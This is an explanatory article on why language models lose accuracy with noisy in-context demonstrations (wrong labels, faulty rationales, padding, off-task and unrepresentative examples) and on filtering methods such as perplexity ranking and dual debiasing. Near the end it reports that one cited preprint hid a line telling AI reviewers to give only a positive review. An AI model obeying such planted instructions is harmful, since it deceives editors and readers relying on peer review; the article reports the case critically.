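# Why language models fail on noisy in-context examples: distractor demonstrations and the limits of clean fine-tuning data

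## What an example in a prompt does, and the ways it can be noisy

A language model is a program that continues text. A user can get it to perform a task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, the text the model receives as input. Researchers call each example a demonstration, and the ability to pick up a task from them in-context learning. Demonstrations usually raise accuracy, but accuracy often falls when some of them are noisy, meaning wrong, irrelevant or untypical. Researchers study how far it falls, why, and whether different training data would prevent it.

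### From next-token prediction to in-context learning

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, a model computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example for the words "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary of only four tokens. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then adds a token to the text, choosing either the most probable one or a random one weighted by the probabilities. The model computes new scores for the longer text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

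Many tasks can be framed as next-token prediction. To classify the sentiment of a sentence, one can write "The sentiment of this sentence is:" after it and check whether the model gives "positive" or "negative" the higher probability as the next token.

The scores depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers of which a large model has billions. Developers set them in pretraining. They run the model over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the weights so that the token that came next receives a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.7 if the model gave the token a probability of 0.5 and about 3 if it gave 0.05. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal about how people phrase praise and complaint. This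 is stored knowledge, meaning what the model can answer from its weights without help from the prompt.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the older form, which uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of a single task. Instruction tuning is a broader form that trains the model on many kinds of questions and commands paired with suitable responses. Both forms change the model's weights, which affects how it responds to every later prompt.

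In-context learning does not change a model's weights. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 demonstrations, followed by a new input to complete. The model processes the demonstrations as text, and they change its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to the next-token scores, and therefore the scores themselves. This effect disappears when the demonstrations are removed. A wrong label in a prompt can therefore affect only the answer to that prompt, unlike one in a fine-tuning dataset, which can have a lasting effect on the weights.

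A prompt with no demonstrations, only an instruction or a question, is a zero-shot prompt.

### One prompt, altered in five ways

Here is a complete prompt with two demonstrations. Each has an input, a short reason and an answer.

```
Decide whether each film review is positive or negative.

Review: The acting is superb and I loved the ending.
Reason: "Superb" and "loved" express praise.
Sentiment: positive

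Review: The jokes are stale and the plot drags.
Reason: "Stale" and "drags" express complaint.
Sentiment: negative

Review: A warm and funny film with a wonderful cast.
Reason:
```

The model continues from the last line by writing a reason and then "Sentiment:", and the next token is its answer. To measure accuracy, a researcher puts several hundred reviews in the last position, one at a time, and counts how often the answer is right.

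Now suppose that the second demonstration stays as it is and something goes wrong with the one about superb acting.

| Kind of demonstration | Input line | Reason line | Answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Review: The acting is superb and I loved the ending. | "Superb" and "loved" express praise. | Sentiment: positive |
| Mislabelled | unchanged | unchanged | Sentiment: negative |
| Wrongly reasoned | unchanged | The review mentions an ending, and a film with an ending is good. | unchanged |
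| Unrepresentative | Review: I can't say the acting is superb or that I loved the ending. | "Can't say" takes back the praise. | Sentiment: negative |
| Padded | Review: The acting is superb and I loved the ending. The cinema has 240 seats and opened in 1987. | unchanged | unchanged |
| Off-task | Country: Peru | The government sits in Lima. | Capital: Lima |

A mislabelled demonstration pairs an input from the task with a wrong answer. A wrongly reasoned demonstration has the right answer but an error in the steps leading to it. The difference matters when cleaning data automatically, because a check against an answer key catches only the mislabelled demonstration. Many experiments on labels leave out the reason line and use only pairs of input and answer.

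An unrepresentative demonstration contains no error, but it differs from the question in a way that can mislead the model. The review that takes back its praise is correctly labelled "negative", whereas the question is a plain favourable review with no negation. If many demonstrations are of this type, "superb" and "loved" repeatedly appear next to the answer "negative", and the model may carry that association over to reviews where the praise is sincere. The same demonstration would have been a good one if the question had been "I can't say I enjoyed this", so nobody can identify an unrepresentative demonstration without also looking at the question.

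Padding also leaves the demonstration correct, but unlike an unrepresentative feature, it can be removed without making the label wrong. Without the sentence about the cinema, an ordinary, correct demonstration remains. Removing "can't" from the unrepresentative review would make its label wrong, because that unusual feature determines the answer. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests both types under the name "task preserving perturbations". One of its padded arithmetic problems adds 7 marbles to 4 and also gives the marbles' weight in kilograms, though the question is still how many marbles there are.

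The off-task demonstration is also correct, but it is a geography exercise. Deleting text can turn the padded demonstration into a clean example of sentiment classification, but not this one. Some cases are borderline, and Qiu and colleagues use one as a control. They replace the reviews in some demonstrations with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" but keep the layout and the two permitted answers, so only the input is off-task.

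A distractor is any text in a prompt that does not help to answer the question. The sentence about cinema seats is a distractor inside an otherwise useful demonstration. A distractor demonstration is a whole demonstration that is irrelevant to the question or points towards a wrong answer. The Peruvian example is one, and so is a mislabelled or unrepresentative demonstration that misleads the model. One demonstration can have several faults at once.

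### Identifying the task and mapping inputs to answers

A wrong label and an irrelevant country have different effects partly because a demonstration can convey two separate things. It can indicate which task the user wants, through its layout, its topic and the set of answers it draws on. It can also show how inputs map to answers, such as which reviews count as positive. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call a model's use of the first kind of information "task recognition" and its use of the second "task learning".

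Their definition of task recognition turns on what the model could do without. If a model relies on task recognition alone, its prediction would be the same had it received the inputs and the answers as two separate lists, with no indication of which answer belongs to which input:

P(answer | question, matched pairs) = P(answer | question, list of inputs, list of answers)

Someone given a set of film reviews and, separately, the labels "positive" and "negative" can guess the task, and so can a pretrained model. The model has already learned what praise looks like, so it can judge a new review without learning anything from examples that pair reviews with labels. But if a company files delivery complaints under "A7" and billing complaints under "B2", the model has to learn that code from the pairs of complaints and labels, because training on web text would not reveal it.

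Pan and colleagues separate the two by changing the labels. In one set-up, they draw each label at random from the permitted set. The topic, wording and answers still identify the task, but the pairing of inputs with labels carries no information. In another, they replace the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, used consistently within each prompt, and remove any wording that describes the task. A model that does well in this second set-up must have used the pairing.

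Some randomly assigned labels will be correct by chance, about half of them when there are two possible answers. Reversing every label is harsher, because the examples then consistently follow a false rule. Studies of mislabelled demonstrations use both methods, and researchers disagree about how much correct labels matter.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four parts of a demonstration: the mapping from inputs to labels, the distribution of the inputs (what sort of text they are), the label space (which answers are possible) and the format that pairs inputs with labels. Any of the last three can help a model identify the task, and an experimenter can damage one while leaving the other two intact. For example, replacing the reviews in a sentiment task with random sentences changes the input distribution but keeps the label space and format.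 Labelling real reviews with random English words damages the label space instead.

The five kinds of noise affect different parts of this scheme. A wrong label corrupts the mapping, but the task is still identifiable because the prompt is plainly about the sentiment of film reviews. Wrong reasoning corrupts only the steps between the input and the answer. An unrepresentative demonstration gives a correct mapping for the inputs it covers, but the sample is skewed and fits rules that would fail on the question. Padding adds material from which a model could infer a false rule, such as that reviews mentioning a year are positive. An off-task demonstration makes the task harder to identify and gives no information about the mapping.

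The scheme is useful for designing experiments, but it may not correspond to two separate processes inside a model. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that appears to learn a new mapping may be matching the pattern in the prompt to a concept from pretraining, which would be an advanced form of recognition. Brown and colleagues had already chosen the term "in-context learning" to be neutral on this point.

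### Measuring the damage: two baselines

An experiment on noisy demonstrations needs two baselines. Comparing accuracy with noisy demonstrations to accuracy with clean ones measures the effect of the noise, and comparing it to zero-shot accuracy shows whether the user would have done better to supply no demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues report both baselines throughout. Without them, their central claim, that correct demonstrations can do harm, would be hard to assess.

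Suppose a model classifies 90% of reviews correctly with clean demonstrations, 80% with noisy ones and 75% zero-shot. The noise lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, but the noisy demonstrations still help, so a user who can't clean them should keep them. If zero-shot accuracy were 85% instead, the noise would lower accuracy by the same 10 points, but the user would gain 5 points by deleting the noisy demonstrations. A study that reported only the fall from 90% to 80% would not show whether noisy demonstrations were better than none.

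A model's zero-shot score can be low because the model has not been shown what form the answer should take. Brown and colleagues point out that even a person can find this hard to understand without an example. A model might understand a review perfectly well but lose the mark because it wrote "favourable" where the scoring program expected "positive". Demonstrations would then raise the score by fixing the format, so even quite bad ones could look helpful. In classification, researchers can largely remove this problem by taking the most probable of the permitted labels, as Min and colleagues do. The problem is harder to avoid with longer answers.

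Comparing with zero-shot also measures the demonstrations' combined effect. Seven good demonstrations and one bad one may give much higher accuracy than zero-shot, but removing the bad one might still improve it. The experimenter has to remove that demonstration and rerun the test to find out.

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, survey work in which accuracy depends on which demonstrations a prompt contains and in what order, even when none of them is faulty. A drop in accuracy on a single prompt might therefore have little to do with noise. Researchers usually repeat each condition with many random selections of demonstrations and compare the averages. Qiu and colleagues use 100 selections in their sentiment experiments.

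Papers also differ in how they express a drop. The absolute drop is the clean accuracy minus the noisy accuracy, in percentage points. The relative drop divides that difference by the clean accuracy. A fall from 90% to 80% is an absolute drop of 10 points and a relative drop of about 11%. A fall from 50% to 40% is also 10 points, but the relative drop is 20%. The two are easy to confuse because papers write both with a percent sign. When Min and colleagues write "absolute" after a percentage, they mean points. Qiu and colleagues describe one model's accuracy on a logic test as dropping by 6.6%, which is the relative drop from 72.9% to 68.1%. The absolute drop is 4.8 points.

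Neither figure accounts for zero-shot accuracy, so Min and colleagues sometimes report the share of the improvement over zero-shot that remains when the demonstrations are noisy. If zero-shot accuracy in the invented case is 75%, clean demonstrations add 15 percentage points and noisy ones add 5, so a third of the improvement remains. If zero-shot accuracy is 85%, clean demonstrations add 5 points and noisy ones subtract 5, so none of the improvement remains.

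## Examples with wrong labels or wrong reasoning

In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that demonstrations keep most of their benefit even when their labels are wrong. Other researchers have since measured losses as large as 68 percentage points. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the size of the model, in how the researchers picked the demonstrations, in whether the wrong labels were random or reversed, and in whether the model chose from a list of answers or wrote its own. The models date from 2019 to 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

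### Random labels in classification

Min and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. They used each model with a direct method, which computes the probability of each permitted label given the question, and a channel method, which computes the probability of the question given each label. The 26 datasets included sentiment, paraphrase and hate-speech classification as well as multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations drawn at random from the training data. The researchers repeated most experiments with five draws, but limited resources restricted GPT-3 and one other large model to six datasets and three draws.

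When Min and colleagues replaced every demonstration label with a random one from the permitted set, nearly all the set-ups lost between 0 and 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The loss was also small with 8 or 32 demonstrations. With only 4, it reached 4.4 points in classification, which they attribute to the high variance of such small sets.

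Min and colleagues then varied the share of wrong labels from none to all. With every label wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its improvement over zero-shot on multiple-choice tasks. On classification tasks, its score fell by nearly 10% but stayed well above zero-shot. Replacing the demonstrations' inputs with random sentences from another source did more damage, and most set-ups lost a further 3 to 16 points. The researchers concluded that the models had already learned the mapping from inputs to labels in pretraining and used the demonstrations mainly to identify the task.

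This result supports only limited conclusions. Random labels are often right by chance. In multiple choice, the options change from one question to the next, so even if every answer is wrong, the examples contain no rule that a model could apply to a new question. Some of the models were also barely better than guessing on many classification datasets with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and give those models less weight.

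MetaICL had the smallest losses, 0.1 to 0.9 points. It is GPT-2 Large, trained further on a collection of datasets with demonstrations in every prompt. Min and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to ignore the mapping and use simpler features of the demonstrations, such as their format.

### Reversed labels teach a wrong rule

Suppose a task has two answers and a share *r* of the demonstrations have the wrong one. Count each correct demonstration as +1 for the true rule and each wrong one as −1, because it fits the opposite rule. The average is

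(1 − *r*) − *r* = 1 − 2*r*

With a quarter of the labels wrong, the average is +0.5, and a clear majority of the labels still follow the true rule. With half wrong, the average is 0 and the labels carry no information about the mapping, so a model can fall back on its stored knowledge of what praise looks like. With all of them wrong, the average is −1. The labels are then as consistent as a perfect set, but they follow the reversed rule, in which praise is negative. A model that learns well from its demonstrations will apply that rule and score below the 50% it would get by guessing. The average is a simplification because it gives every demonstration equal weight.

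Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested this on six datasets with two possible answers each, including sentiment, hate speech and duplicate questions. They put 32 demonstrations in the prompt, 16 per answer, which was twice as many as Min and colleagues used. They reversed a growing share of the demonstrations' labels and measured accuracy against the original answer key on 100 test questions per dataset.

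The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label reversed. If it had followed the reversed rule perfectly, it would have scored 9.7%. The accuracy of small models hardly changed, and many stayed at or above chance. The original GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell to about chance but not significantly below it. This fits with the earlier finding, because GPT-3 lost a few points at most when its labels were random and far more when they were all reversed. GPT-J's loss in classification also fits, because most of the classification datasets in that test had only two possible answers, so making every label wrong reversed them.

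In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar" to test whether models could learn a mapping without help from the labels' meaning. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. On a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, two smaller versions of OpenAI's Codex scored close to chance, while the largest scored above 80%.

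Together, the two experiments suggest that the ability to learn from demonstrations makes a model more vulnerable to consistent errors. A small model that keeps its accuracy under reversed labels may be failing to use the labels. If so, it would also fail to use labels that are correct but unfamiliar.

When every label was reversed, Google's PaLM models followed the examples often enough to score as low as 31%, whereas Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, did no worse than guessing. Yet Flan-PaLM was better at learning the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar", by 9.6% at the smallest size. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's ability to learn a mapping but increases its reliance on the meaning of the labels even more. Their evidence comes from one family of models. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, from a family also tuned to follow instructions, followed reversed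 labels most of the time. Wei and colleagues did not compare that family with the original GPT-3 because they could not establish whether tuning was the only difference.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tests LLaMA and Falcon models and averages results over 100 runs. When a model did better than chance with correct labels, reversing the labels usually made it significantly worse. The study compares both accuracy and the probability assigned to the correct answer, since that probability can fall without changing accuracy. For example, if wrong labels lower the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60, the model still answers correctly, but a little more noise could change its answer.

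### Similar demonstrations do more harm than random ones

Even random labels can hurt performance if the demonstrations resemble the question. In *Dual Debiasing for Noisy In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Liang, Ahn and colleagues (2025) write that the result of Min and colleagues (2022) applies to randomly chosen demonstrations and certain combinations of model and dataset. They add that a reply by Yoo and colleagues (2022) found significant losses in performance across a broader range of settings.

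Many systems keep a large store of examples and retrieve the ones most like each new question, rather than choosing demonstrations at random. In *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this setup by corrupting a share of the labels in the store, retrieving demonstrations for each question and measuring accuracy. They argue that real stores also contain wrong labels because annotators often face ambiguous cases, for example when labelling hate speech. They used ten demonstrations per prompt, three classification datasets and three models with between 2.7 and 7 billion weights.

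Mistral 7B correctly classified 74.6% of tweets in a hate speech task when all the labels in the store of examples were right, 71.5% when a tenth were wrong, and 57.5% when half were wrong. With a different retrieval method, GPT-Neo, the smallest of the three models, dropped from 78.4% to 51.5% on paraphrase detection when half the labels were wrong. Both tasks have two possible answers, so random labels would also be about half wrong, but these losses of 17 and 27 points are far larger than the 0 to 5 points that Min and colleagues found with random labels.

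Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, compared ways of selecting demonstrations. They tested GPT-Neo on sentiment and news topic classification with increasingly noisy labels. The noise barely hurt accuracy when they picked demonstrations at random, but hurt it considerably when they picked those most similar to the test input or used a method that also favours variety.

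This is probably because a similar demonstration has more influence on the answer. If the question is "A warm and funny film with a wonderful cast" and the prompt contains "A warm, funny film with a fine cast", the model is likely to reuse that demonstration's label. That is why retrieval helps when the labels are right. By contrast, one of Kang and colleagues' retrieval methods returned mostly harmless tweets as demonstrations for the hate-speech task, and accuracy was lower but also less sensitive to noise.

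Kang and colleagues propose correcting the labels before the main model receives them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to take ten demonstrations, some mislabelled, and output ten corrected labels. With half the hate-speech labels wrong, this raised GPT-Neo's accuracy from 50.3% to 64.0%, compared with 65.7% when the labels were clean.

The corrector can add more errors than it removes. On film reviews with five grades, from "terrible" to "great", 32.7% of its output labels were wrong when 10% of the original labels were. GPT-Neo's accuracy still stayed level, perhaps because the corrector tends to confuse neighbouring grades, which would mislead the model less than grades picked at random. The method also needs a clean set to learn from, equal to a tenth of the training data, or 900 tweets in the hate-speech task. A user with 900 checked examples could take all the demonstrations from those,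 but Kang and colleagues do not test this as a baseline.

### When the model writes its own answer

Wrong labels do less harm in classification than in open questions, because a wrong label is still one of the permitted answers and so shows the model what an answer should look like. On open questions, Gao and colleagues found large performance losses even with randomly selected demonstrations.

They tested Llama 2 7B on six datasets covering question answering, reading comprehension and code generation. They corrupted 20%, 40% or 60% of the answers in the store, using wrong answers that were either related to the question and generated with ChatGPT, or unrelated and taken from a different task. They counted a response as correct only if it exactly matched the answer key.

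One example from Gao and colleagues asks for the smallest structural and functional unit of living things, and the right answer is "cells". The prompt contains one demonstration, which asks for the smallest unit of an organ. The model copied the demonstration's answer when it was "cells", and also when Gao and colleagues changed it to the related but wrong "tissues" or to "Earth". Copying would normally have been a good strategy because the two questions are so alike.

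The scores below are percentages of exact matches on SciQ, a set of science questions, and GeoQuery, a code-generation task.

| Dataset and selection of demonstrations | All answers correct | 60% wrong but related | 60% wrong and unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, random | 68.2 | 49.5 | 28.2 |
| SciQ, most similar | 68.6 | 49.5 | 29.3 |
| GeoQuery, random | 28.0 | 26.3 | 14.1 |
| GeoQuery, most similar | 44.2 | 34.9 | 10.0 |

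On GeoQuery, picking similar demonstrations adds 16 points when the answers are clean, but it does worse than picking at random when 60% of the answers are wrong and unrelated.

Unrelated answers do more harm than related ones throughout the table. Gao and colleagues suggest that a related answer still helps the model recognise the task. "Tissues" is wrong, but it is a biological term from the accompanying passage, which is the kind of answer the question calls for. "Earth" corrupts both the mapping from question to answer and the set of plausible answers. The random labels used by Min and colleagues left that set intact, so the comparison with their work is uneven.

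With noisy answers, prompts with eight demonstrations generally did worse than prompts with two, although more demonstrations had helped when the answers were clean. The effect of adding noisy demonstrations might depend on whether a single one raises or lowers accuracy relative to zero-shot. If it raises accuracy, it has conveyed something useful that similar demonstrations may add to, but if it lowers accuracy, more of them could make things worse. The experiments on labels and answers described so far do not test this hypothesis.

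### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Many prompts include the steps that lead to each answer, because models often solve multi-step problems better when they write out the steps themselves. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting and the steps a rationale. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a rationale contains faulty steps but the question and answer are correct.

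The dataset contains 26,391 questions in three areas. The arithmetic questions ask for sums in base 9 or base 11. The symbolic questions ask the model to translate commands such as "turn around right" into sequences of actions, and the commonsense questions ask how two family members are related.

To create noise, they inserted extra steps between the correct ones:

step 1, extra step, step 2, extra step, step 3, ...

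The rationales kept every correct step in place, and a noise ratio set how often an extra step appeared. For the arithmetic questions, whose rationales have eight steps, a ratio of 0.3 added two steps and a ratio of 0.8 added six.

The extra steps were either irrelevant or inaccurate. An irrelevant step is true but unrelated to the question, such as a sentence listing the Earth's five oceans in the middle of a calculation. An inaccurate step is relevant but contains an error, such as "5 + 5 = 10" in a base-9 calculation, where the sum is written 11. Zhou and colleagues' irrelevant steps are a form of padding, whereas Gao and colleagues use "irrelevant noise" to mean wrong answers.

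Their main tests used GPT-3.5 with three demonstrations per prompt. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Task | Clean steps | Irrelevant, ratio 0.3 | Irrelevant, ratio 0.8 | Inaccurate, ratio 0.3 | Inaccurate, ratio 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 sums | 46.4 | 39.3 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 6.0 |
| Base-11 sums | 23.9 | 19.1 | 10.7 | 14.0 | 3.6 |
| Commands, same length as the demonstrations | 32.7 | 28.1 | 23.0 | 29.1 | 22.7 |
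| Commands, longer than the demonstrations | 9.2 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Family relations | 45.7 | 44.3 | 41.4 | 36.7 | 28.3 |

At the higher ratio of inaccurate steps, base-9 accuracy fell by 40 points, even though the prompt included all the correct steps and every answer in it was right.

The two kinds of noise differ most in arithmetic, where irrelevant steps lowered scores by up to 20 points and inaccurate steps by up to 40. On the command tasks, they did about equal damage. The tasks may differ because of what the model has to learn from the demonstrations. Sums in an unusual base require a procedure that conflicts with ordinary arithmetic, which the model has learned far better, so an inserted base-10 sum can push it back to the ordinary procedure. In the family relations task, the model has already learned that a father's brother is an uncle, and irrelevant facts about genetics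 lowered its score by at most 4 points.

Zhou and colleagues also tried methods that need no outside help. One common method has the model solve a problem several times and takes the most frequent answer. It raised base-9 accuracy from 46.4% to 61.5% with clean steps, but only from 6.0% to 7.5% with inaccurate steps at the highest ratio. Voting removes occasional errors but cannot help much when most of the attempts follow the same wrong procedure. Prompting the model to review and correct its response lowered base-9 accuracy to 24.3% even with clean steps. A third method hides parts of the prompt and has the model reconstruct them. With inaccurate steps, it raised average accuracy on family relations from 32.8% to 56.3% but lowered accuracy on the shorter commands from 26.0% to 10.5%.

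Their remedy requires one demonstration the user knows is clean. The model rewrites each noisy rationale using the clean one as a guide. The software then selects among the rewritten versions, has the model solve the question along several lines of reasoning, and takes a vote on the answer. This improved accuracy by 17.8% on average. Checking one worked solution by hand is a modest requirement if the user can recognise an error in it.

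### Filtering out wrong answers by perplexity

If nobody can check the examples by hand, the model's own probabilities may help to find the bad ones. Perplexity is a measure of how improbable a model finds a piece of text. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + ... + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, their perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each point. If the second token has a probability of 0.02 instead, the perplexity is 10. Wrong answers should tend to have a higher perplexity because they are less likely to follow the question. For example, "Earth" rarely follows a question about the smallest unit of an organ.

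Gao and colleagues confirmed this tendency, but the difference in perplexity between right and wrong answers was small. A difficult mathematics question with the right answer can have a higher perplexity than an everyday question with a wrong one. They also computed perplexity over the question and answer together, so a one-word answer contributes very little to the average.

Local perplexity ranking compares each example only with similar ones. For each demonstration the retriever selects, the method finds the four nearest examples in the store and ranks all five by perplexity. If the demonstration falls in the higher-perplexity half, the method replaces it with its nearest neighbour from the lower half. Similar questions should be about equally difficult, so an unusually high perplexity within the group probably comes from a wrong answer.

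On SciQ, with 60% of the answers wrong and unrelated, the method raised the score from 29.3% to 48.1%, still well below the 68.6% reached with clean answers. The method also needs a capable model. With the same level of noise, it added about 5 points for OPT-6.7B but less than half a point for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

Ranking stops working well when most of the stored examples have wrong answers. It can identify the most plausible of five examples, but it does not show whether that example is correct. If errors are spread evenly and 20% of the answers are wrong, all five will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. That rises to about 8% when 60% of the answers are wrong, and to 59% when 90% are. The measured gains shrink accordingly. With similar demonstrations and unrelated wrong answers, Gao and colleagues' method added on average 10 points at 60% noise and 0.9 points at 90%.

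Liang and colleagues address this by changing the comparison group. They start with L(answer | question), the average penalty per token of the answer given the question. It is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. They then correct it for two sources of bias.

One is that some answers are common in any text. "London" may have a low penalty even after a question to which it is not the answer. Liang and colleagues therefore divide by the penalty the answer has on its own, without the question:

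ratio = L(answer | question) / L(answer)

The other bias comes from the topic. When they calculated these ratios with Gemma 2B, a small Google model, correct dates had much higher ratios than correct names of sports teams, and many correct dates overlapped with wrong teams. To remove this bias, they pair the same question with 50 substitute answers from a large collection and calculate the ratio for each. The cleanliness score is

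score = average ratio of the substitutes / ratio of the actual answer

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Peru?" and the substitutes have an average ratio of 0.8. If "Lima" has a penalty of 0.4 after the question and 4.0 on its own, its ratio is 0.1 and its score is 8. If "London" has penalties of 2.4 and 3.0, its ratio is 0.8 and its score is 1, so it is no better than a random substitute. The substitutes are almost always wrong, however many errors the store contains, so the score does not depend on most of the store being correct.

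The software then fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores of all the examples in the store, treats the lower curve as the wrong examples, and deletes every example that is more likely to belong to that curve. The results below are percentages for Llama 2 7B on SciQ, with similar demonstrations and unrelated wrong answers.

| Share of wrong answers | No filter | Local perplexity ranking | Dual debiasing |
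|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| 20% | 67.2 | 64.1 | 74.1 |
| 40% | 51.8 | 57.0 | 73.6 |
| 60% | 37.0 | 41.2 | 74.9 |
| 80% | 18.6 | 22.8 | 75.3 |

Dual debiasing keeps the score at the clean level throughout. The paper's text gives the method's gain at 80% noise as 37.94 points, but according to the paper's results, 37.94 is the gain at 60% noise and the gain at 80% is 56.78.

Results on WebQ, a set of questions people had asked Google, were weaker. With 80% of the answers wrong and unrelated, the filter raised the score from 7.1% to 29.3%, still well below the 44.1% scored without noise. Applied to a clean store, it lowered the score to 36.3%. It must have deleted useful examples, perhaps because the software looks for two groups even when there is only one. The filter was also worse at catching wrong examples with long answers. In one WebQ test, 36% of the wrong examples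 it missed had answers of more than seven tokens, compared with 12% of those it caught.

The advantage over local perplexity ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. In Gao and colleagues' tests, ranking added 19 points on SciQ at 60% noise, but in Liang and colleagues' tests it added 4. On a clean WebQ store, ranking lowered the score by 1 point in Gao and colleagues' tests and by 18 in Liang and colleagues' tests. Gao and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which may explain part of the gap. Liang and colleagues also tried two sources of substitute answers and reported the better result, which somewhat favors their method.

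The published paper's introduction also contains a line instructing AI reviewers to give only a positive review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists the preprint as one of seven with the same wording. Readers therefore have less reason to rely on peer review here, and a replication by another group would be more useful than usual, though the line does not show that the measurements are wrong.

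Liang and colleagues warn that their filter may discard valid but unusual demonstrations, particularly in specialised fields that were rare in pretraining. Any filter that relies on the model's own probabilities has this weakness, because the model can assign a low probability to a correct answer. Such a filter could not separate right from wrong complaint codes such as "A7" and "B2", which a model can learn only from correct demonstrations.

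## Examples that are correct and still mislead

Examples in a prompt can lower accuracy even when every answer and reasoning step is correct. Qiu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing correctness from usefulness. A demonstration is correct if its answer follows from the task, and useful if including it lowers the expected error on the questions the model has to answer. Checking a demonstration on its own can show that it is correct but not that it is useful, because usefulness also depends on those questions and on the other demonstrations in the prompt.

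### How a correct example can have negative utility

Let *g*(*x*) be the right answer to an input *x*. A demonstration with input *x* and answer *y* is correct if *y* = *g*(*x*). Now let *D* be the full set of demonstrations and R(*D*) the expected error rate on the questions when the prompt contains *D*. The utility of demonstration *i* is

utility of *i* = R(*D* without *i*) − R(*D*)

If the model gets 12% of the questions wrong with the demonstration in the prompt and 10% wrong without it, the demonstration's utility is −2 percentage points. It is then worth removing, even if its answer is right.

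Suppose that a prompt mixes plain film reviews with negated ones such as "I can't say the acting is superb", all correctly labelled. Some demonstrations may influence the model more than others, so let *w* be one negated demonstration's share of the total influence, and *m* the combined share of all the negated ones. If the user removes that demonstration and the other shares grow in proportion, the combined share becomes

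new *m* = (*m* − *w*) / (1 − *w*)

Removing a negated demonstration lowers *m* as long as the prompt also contains plain reviews. With 32 equally influential demonstrations, half of them negated, *m* falls from 0.5 to about 0.484. If the questions are plain reviews and the model makes more errors as *m* rises, the removal reduces errors, so the demonstration has negative utility. If the questions are negated reviews, a higher *m* may reduce errors, in which case the same demonstration has positive utility.

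Only an experiment can show whether errors rise with *m*. Qiu and colleagues tested this by replacing clean demonstrations with altered ones, not by removing demonstrations one at a time. Any drop from clean accuracy therefore reflects both the harm done by the altered demonstrations and the loss of the clean ones, so the comparison with zero-shot accuracy is particularly important.

### Negated reviews, extra facts and irrelevant quantities

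The sentiment experiment used 32 demonstrations per prompt. The altered ones were edited to reverse their meaning, and their labels were changed to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say ..." and its label changed from positive to negative. Every demonstration also included an instruction saying that the task was sentiment analysis. The questions were unaltered. The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the 15 models.

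| Model | Zero-shot | None altered | 8 altered | 16 altered | 24 altered | 32 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
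| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 |

A few altered demonstrations did little harm. With 8 out of 32 altered, Llama 2 7B still scored higher than with no demonstrations (zero-shot). With 16 altered, it and Llama 3.1 8B fell below their zero-shot scores. With all 32 altered, 12 of the 15 models scored below zero-shot, five of them by less than a point. Larger models usually lost less, but Llama 2 70B lost more than the 13B version.

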